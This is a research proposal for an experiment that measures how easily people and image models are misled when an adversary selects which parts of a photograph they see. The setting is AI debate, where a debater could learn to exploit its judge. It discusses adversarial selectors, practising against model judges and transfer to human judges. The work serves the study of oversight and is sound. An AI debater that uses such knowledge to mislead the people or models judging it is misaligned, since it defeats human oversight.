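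Another remedy is to search for misleading masks by testing people directly. Researchers could show 16 masks of a photograph to ten people each, keep the most misleading ones, change a cell or two and try again with new people. This needs no predictor, but it covers very few masks, and luck can distort the results. If people's true accuracy were 70% on all 16 masks, the lowest accuracy measured on any mask would still average about 44% by chance. The final masks therefore need another test with new people.

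The remaining option is to give every selector the same number of queries. This is fair, but on its own it could make every judge look safe, because a selector may not find many misleading fragments in a few hundred queries.

The proposal combines all three remedies. For people as a group and for each of the two models, researchers collect 50,000 answers to random masks of a separate set of photographs and train a predictor on them. They then collect 10,000 answers to the masks that the predictor expects to be most misleading, retrain it, and repeat this step once. To match the treatment of people, the models return only an answer, without a probability. The first stage needs 500 people to judge 100 photographs each, which is feasible because Wei and colleagues collected more than twice as many answers for their ambiguous digits.

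The search with fresh participants then checks the predictor on about 40 photographs. If it finds masks that mislead people much more than those the predictor chose, the predictor fails to capture some of what misleads people.

Researchers should also search the two models without a query limit and report those results separately. The equal-budget result shows which judge is easier to mislead with the same effort. The unlimited result is closer to what could happen in training, where a debater can try its moves on a model judge any number of times.

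Comparing the two results for the small network also gives some idea of what the predictor misses. If the masks found by trying every one lower the network's accuracy by 40 points, and the predictor's choices lower it by only 25, the predictor for people has probably missed some of their weaknesses too. But it may have missed a different share, so scaling up the human result by the same ratio would be unreliable.

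### How a poor predictor makes people look safe

Suppose people judge a photograph correctly 70% of the time under most of its 58,905 masks, but only 20% of the time under 100 of them. An adversary who could find one of those 100 would lower their accuracy by 50 percentage points.

Now suppose the predictor correctly flags all 100 misleading masks but also wrongly flags just 1% of the others, or 588 masks. An adversary who picks a flagged mask at random would find a misleading one only 100 times in 688, or 15% of the time. People's accuracy would then be about 63%, and their measured exploitability would be 7 points when it should be 50.

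The adversary makes this worse by searching for extreme predictions, which are often wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that an adversary can push a predictor into situations that never came up in its training data, and suggest retraining it on people's responses to the adversary. In the example, if retraining removed nine in ten of the false flags, 63% of the remaining flags would be correct and measured exploitability would rise to 31 points, which would still be too low.

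*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives a real example of this problem. It describes a program that learned to beat a superhuman Go network but lost to one of its own creators, a novice. The program also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ended up with roughly a novice's rank. But it planned its moves against people as if they would play like a version of the network. The result shows that people don't share the network's weakness, but a program with a better model of human players might find other weaknesses in them.

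Even a good predictor may not lead to the worst case. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe a contest based on nearly the same reward game, with 3,521 players. Their entry used a handwritten rule that gave rewards for the target square in a regular pattern, because people seem to like regularity. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry and almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary. The contest's organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), instead report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that mathematical models of choice worked best.

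The proposed experiment should also include a handwritten rule for choosing which fragments to show. The rule could be to show only parts that the two possible objects share, such as the fur and collar of a cat that could be mistaken for a dog.

The accuracy loss that researchers measure in people is a minimum, because a better selector might find more misleading masks. The loss for the small network is exact, because it can be tested on every mask. If people lose more accuracy than the network does after an unlimited search, they are easier to exploit on these photographs, but if they lose less, the selector may just not have been good enough.

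### Showing every selection to every judge

Judges could lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons. To check for this, researchers can also show each judge the masks selected against the other two. Dezfouli and colleagues ran a small version of this test. Their adversary for people made a simple learning algorithm choose the target 55.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the adversary designed for that algorithm. The algorithm's adversary reached 58.1% against the network that imitated people, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that network. Since 50% would mean no preference, both adversaries lost most of their effect when they were switched.

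Here is what such a transfer table might look like for the proposed experiment, with invented accuracies:

| Cells selected | People | Small network | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Against people | 52% | 66% | 60% |
| Against the small network | 68% | 30% | 64% |
| Against the vision-language model | 61% | 63% | 40% |

In this example, masks selected to mislead people lowered their scores by 18 points. Masks selected to mislead the vision-language model lowered people's scores by 9 points, half as much, and those selected to mislead the small network lowered them by only 2. A debater would therefore be a real threat to people after practicing on the vision-language model, but not after practicing on the small network.

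The table also provides a check on the predictor of human answers. If masks selected against the vision-language model misled people more than masks selected against people did, the predictor would be poor, and researchers would have to improve it before drawing conclusions about how easy people are to exploit.

### How many trials it takes

The main result is a difference of differences:

(people's accuracy on random cells − people's accuracy on adversarial cells) − (model's accuracy on random cells − model's accuracy on adversarial cells)

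A positive number means people are easier to exploit than the model. The number depends on four measured accuracies, whose chance errors add up, so the test needs more trials than an ordinary comparison of two accuracies.

If all four accuracies are near 70%, the number of independent trials needed for each of them is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 660

The 0.7 × 0.3 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, and the 4 is the number of accuracies. The 0.1 is the smallest difference worth detecting, 10 points. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Comparing people with one model therefore takes about 2,640 trials in total. Accuracies closer to 50% would need more trials, up to about 785 for each accuracy. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take four times as many trials.

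These figures assume that every answer is independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person contributes *m* answers to a condition and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises 660 to 957, so the proposal uses 960 photographs. People see six kinds of mask, counting the two extra rows of the transfer table, so 96 people can each judge 60 photographs, ten of each kind. Every photograph then appears once in each condition. The test may need fewer than 960 photographs, because the same people judge random and adversarial cells, so differences in general ability partly cancel out.

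The test is a manageable size. Kang and colleagues collected 35,136 answers from 153 people. Training the predictor would take most of the resources for this test.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a sensible way to measure how much its answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing the model on more photographs. *AppCon-Bench* (2026), which tests how people and models judge the appearance of materials, collected seven human answers per question and ran each model seven times. Seven runs of one model aren't equivalent to answers from seven people, because the runs all come from a single judge. A claim about vision-language models in general would require testing several of them.

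### When the judges start at different levels

People and models are unlikely to be equally accurate on random cells. On Pu and colleagues' hidden pictures, people scored more than twice as high as the models that answered the same questions.

In the invented example near the beginning, a person's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% and a model's from 60% to 45%. There are several reasonable ways to compare them:

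| Measure | Person | Model | More exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 15 | Person |
| Share of the advantage over guessing lost | 67% | 150% | Model |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.61 | Person |

(The log-odds of an accuracy *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which treats a change from 90% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 55%. The model lost 150% of its advantage because it ended up below the level of guessing.)

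Since no formula can settle which of these is right, it is better to choose photographs on which people and the vision-language model start out equally accurate. Researchers could test a larger collection in the pilot and keep a set on which both average about 70% with random cells. They would then have to measure both accuracies again with new masks and new people, because some photographs will have looked suitable only by luck, and their scores will move back toward the usual level.

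Matching also has a drawback. If models are much better than people on ordinary photographs, the matched set will contain unusually many photographs that are hard for models. Researchers should therefore report the results for the full collection as well. If the ranking changes from one measure to another, and the matched photographs don't show a clear difference either, the result is inconclusive.

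### Warnings, practice, time, order and abstention

The main version of the test leaves out several things that could help or hurt the judge. Researchers can test the effect of each one on a separate group of people, and on the vision-language model under the same conditions where possible.

A test comparing people and models should warn both that they may be deceived, or warn neither. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) tested whether a program could hide where it was heading. It told its 69 human participants that the program might try to deceive them, but the algorithm doing the same guessing task wasn't given this information. The results therefore can't show how people and the algorithm would compare if both knew, or neither did.

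A badly worded warning would give away the answer in the proposed experiment. If people know that an adversary who wants them to say "dog" chose the cells, they can just say "cat". The warning should instead say that the selector earns money if they answer "dog", which may or may not be the right answer. For this warning to be honest, the group has to see as many masks from helpers as from adversaries. People should also be told when the cells were chosen at random, since their accuracy on those cells is the baseline.

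A warning should help judges who see the cells correctly but forget that somebody chose them, though it may not help if the cells really look like a dog. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found that two models reported many of the illusions people see and, like people, kept reporting them after being told the truth.

Another group practices on 60 extra photographs, seeing each one in full after answering. They see the full photograph because feedback that didn't reveal the hidden evidence didn't help people in Enke's experiment. Researchers can put the same 60 examples in the vision-language model's instructions and train a copy of the small network on them. Comparing these people with a judge trained on 600,000 games of the protocol would be unfair because the judge would have had far more practice.

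Whether people or models look better could depend on how long people see the image. Kang and colleagues showed people images for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, with the question either before or only after the image. People's accuracy ranged from 66.9% with 80 milliseconds and the question only afterward to 81.0% with unlimited time and the question beforehand. Of 20 models, 13 outscored people in the 66.9% condition and 6 did in the 81.0% condition. The proposed experiment gives people unlimited time in its main condition and, as an extra test, shows the cells to another group for half a second.

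To test whether order matters, researchers can reveal the same four cells one at a time, with the most misleading one either first or last. Any difference in final judgments must then come from the order, because the evidence is identical by the end. The small network receives only the final mask, so this test applies only to people and the vision-language model.

The last group can answer "don't know". With two options, a guess is right half the time, so people need a reason to abstain. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two, and "don't know" scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the judge is more than two-thirds sure. The results should include how often each judge abstains.

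Testing whether a warning helps people more than it helps the model requires comparing eight accuracies instead of four. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,320 independent trials per accuracy, or 10,560 in total. With fewer trials, the results can only suggest what to test next.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Funke and colleagues showed that a network has its own sharp recognition gap when the search uses the network's answers. They also listed five points to check when comparing people and machines, the most obvious of which is to match the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In the proposed experiment, all judges see the same masks with the same options, and people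 and the vision-language model read the same instructions.

Even when people and models get identical pictures, the conditions can be unequal. Kang and colleagues found that nearly all models of one type correctly answered some questions about tiny details in large images that most people missed, probably because people couldn't make out the details on the screen. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes what a person or machine does on a test from what they can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, summarize his advice as limiting machines like humans, limiting humans like machines, and adapting the task to each. Here, that means showing the cells to every judge, human or model, at a resolution people can see clearly on an ordinary screen.

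The test should also check whether the strange format is causing a model's errors. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra demands in a task can hide what a model can do. A vision-language model might fail because it has rarely seen a picture that is mostly grey squares. Some trials should therefore show the whole photograph, and others should show half the cells. If the model does well with the whole photograph but very badly with half the cells, we can learn little from its score with four cells about how it handles selected evidence.

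The small network has an advantage because it trained on thousands of masked pictures and the other judges did not. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) calls it unfair to compare models trained on partly hidden objects with models trained only on whole ones. People have seen many partly hidden objects, but not through four square holes. A few dozen warm-up trials with randomly chosen cells would reduce the network's advantage without teaching the other judges about adversaries.

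Funke and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model with a good score uses a humanlike method. They trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right 99.95% of the time. Its accuracy fell nearly to chance when they changed the color or thickness of the lines, although people would hardly notice these changes. A judge that resists the adversary on one set of photographs may fail on another, so the experiment needs a second set from a different source and at least two different numbers of cells.

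They also warn that even a clear difference in exploitability wouldn't show its cause, because people and models differ in experience, training and how they process images. Researchers tend to treat human perception as the standard, so to avoid favoring people, they shouldn't remove photographs just because people find them hard.

Cowley and colleagues add ordinary precautions from psychology, including a pilot study, random order, questions that catch inattentive participants, and a report of how much people differ. Inattention matters more than usual here because a participant who clicks at random has an exploitability of zero, which makes people look harder to exploit. Excluding participants for wrong answers on adversarial trials would have a similar effect, since it would remove the people who were most misled. Researchers should instead use separate, easy questions to decide whom to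 exclude, and do so before they look at the results.

Few studies report these details. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests made up of questions about images. About half of the papers gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting which people took part, under which conditions, and how the researchers made those conditions comparable to the model's.

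### Reading the results

The two rival expectations were that people resist because they need to see meaningful parts, and that they yield because they ignore how somebody selected the evidence. They predict different patterns:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| People fall to about 50% with low confidence, and a model that started level with them falls much further | People resist because they need meaningful parts |
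| People fall well below 50% with high confidence, and a warning restores much of the loss | People yield because they ignore the selection |
| People fall well below 50%, and a warning makes no difference | People yield, but because the cells look like the wrong object |
| People hardly lose any accuracy, although their predictor expected a large loss | Undecided, because the predictor failed |
| People and the model lose about the same amount | Undecided, unless the experiment is much larger |

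With 660 independent trials for each accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference of differences is about 7 points either way. If the measured difference is 10 points, the true difference could be anything from 3 to 17. A measured difference of zero wouldn't show that people and models are equally exploitable, because either could still be up to 7 points worse.

If people average about 50%, the spread of their scores can help show whether they are all guessing or whether some resist and others are fooled. If everyone guesses on their ten adversarial trials, the standard deviation of their scores will be about 1.6 right answers. If half of the people are 80% accurate and the other half 20%, it will be about 3.3. But scores could also be close together if people are sure of the right answer on some photographs and sure of the wrong one on others. Asking how confident they are would help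 distinguish this from guessing.

The result could also depend on the model. If people are harder to exploit than the small network but easier to exploit than the vision-language model, neither expectation is right about models in general. In practice, the answer would then depend on which model somebody plans to use as a judge.

### What photographs can't show about arguments

A selector in this experiment can only show cells, while a debater can also tell the judge what a cell means, point out what the opponent avoided, or make a claim and challenge the opponent to disprove it. People who resist four misleading cells might still believe a persuasive explanation of them. People who are misled by the cells might also judge correctly if an honest debater explains why a patch of fur that looks like a dog's belongs to a cat.

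Sentences chosen to mislead a model influenced people much more than selected pixels helped them, so low transfer between models and people on photographs would be weak evidence about quotations. Long documents also offer far more to choose from. In a story of 27,700 characters, a single 250-character quotation can start in more than 27,000 places.

The same design would be hard to use with text. Reading one of Khan and colleagues' 900-word transcripts takes about four minutes, so 50,000 human judgments would take more than 3,300 hours. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* is a project to build models of how people judge debates, with a first version targeted for September 2026. It tests, for example, whether the winner changes when the same advantage moves from one side to the other. A good model of this kind could replace the predictor.

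A text experiment would also need a different baseline, because judges who saw random lines from a long story would start with close to 50% accuracy. They would start with higher accuracy if a program picked quotations for their similarity to the question, without favoring either answer. The experiment would then measure how much biased selection harms accuracy compared with neutral selection. This is not quite exploitability as defined here, but it may be closer to what matters when people judge a debate about a document.
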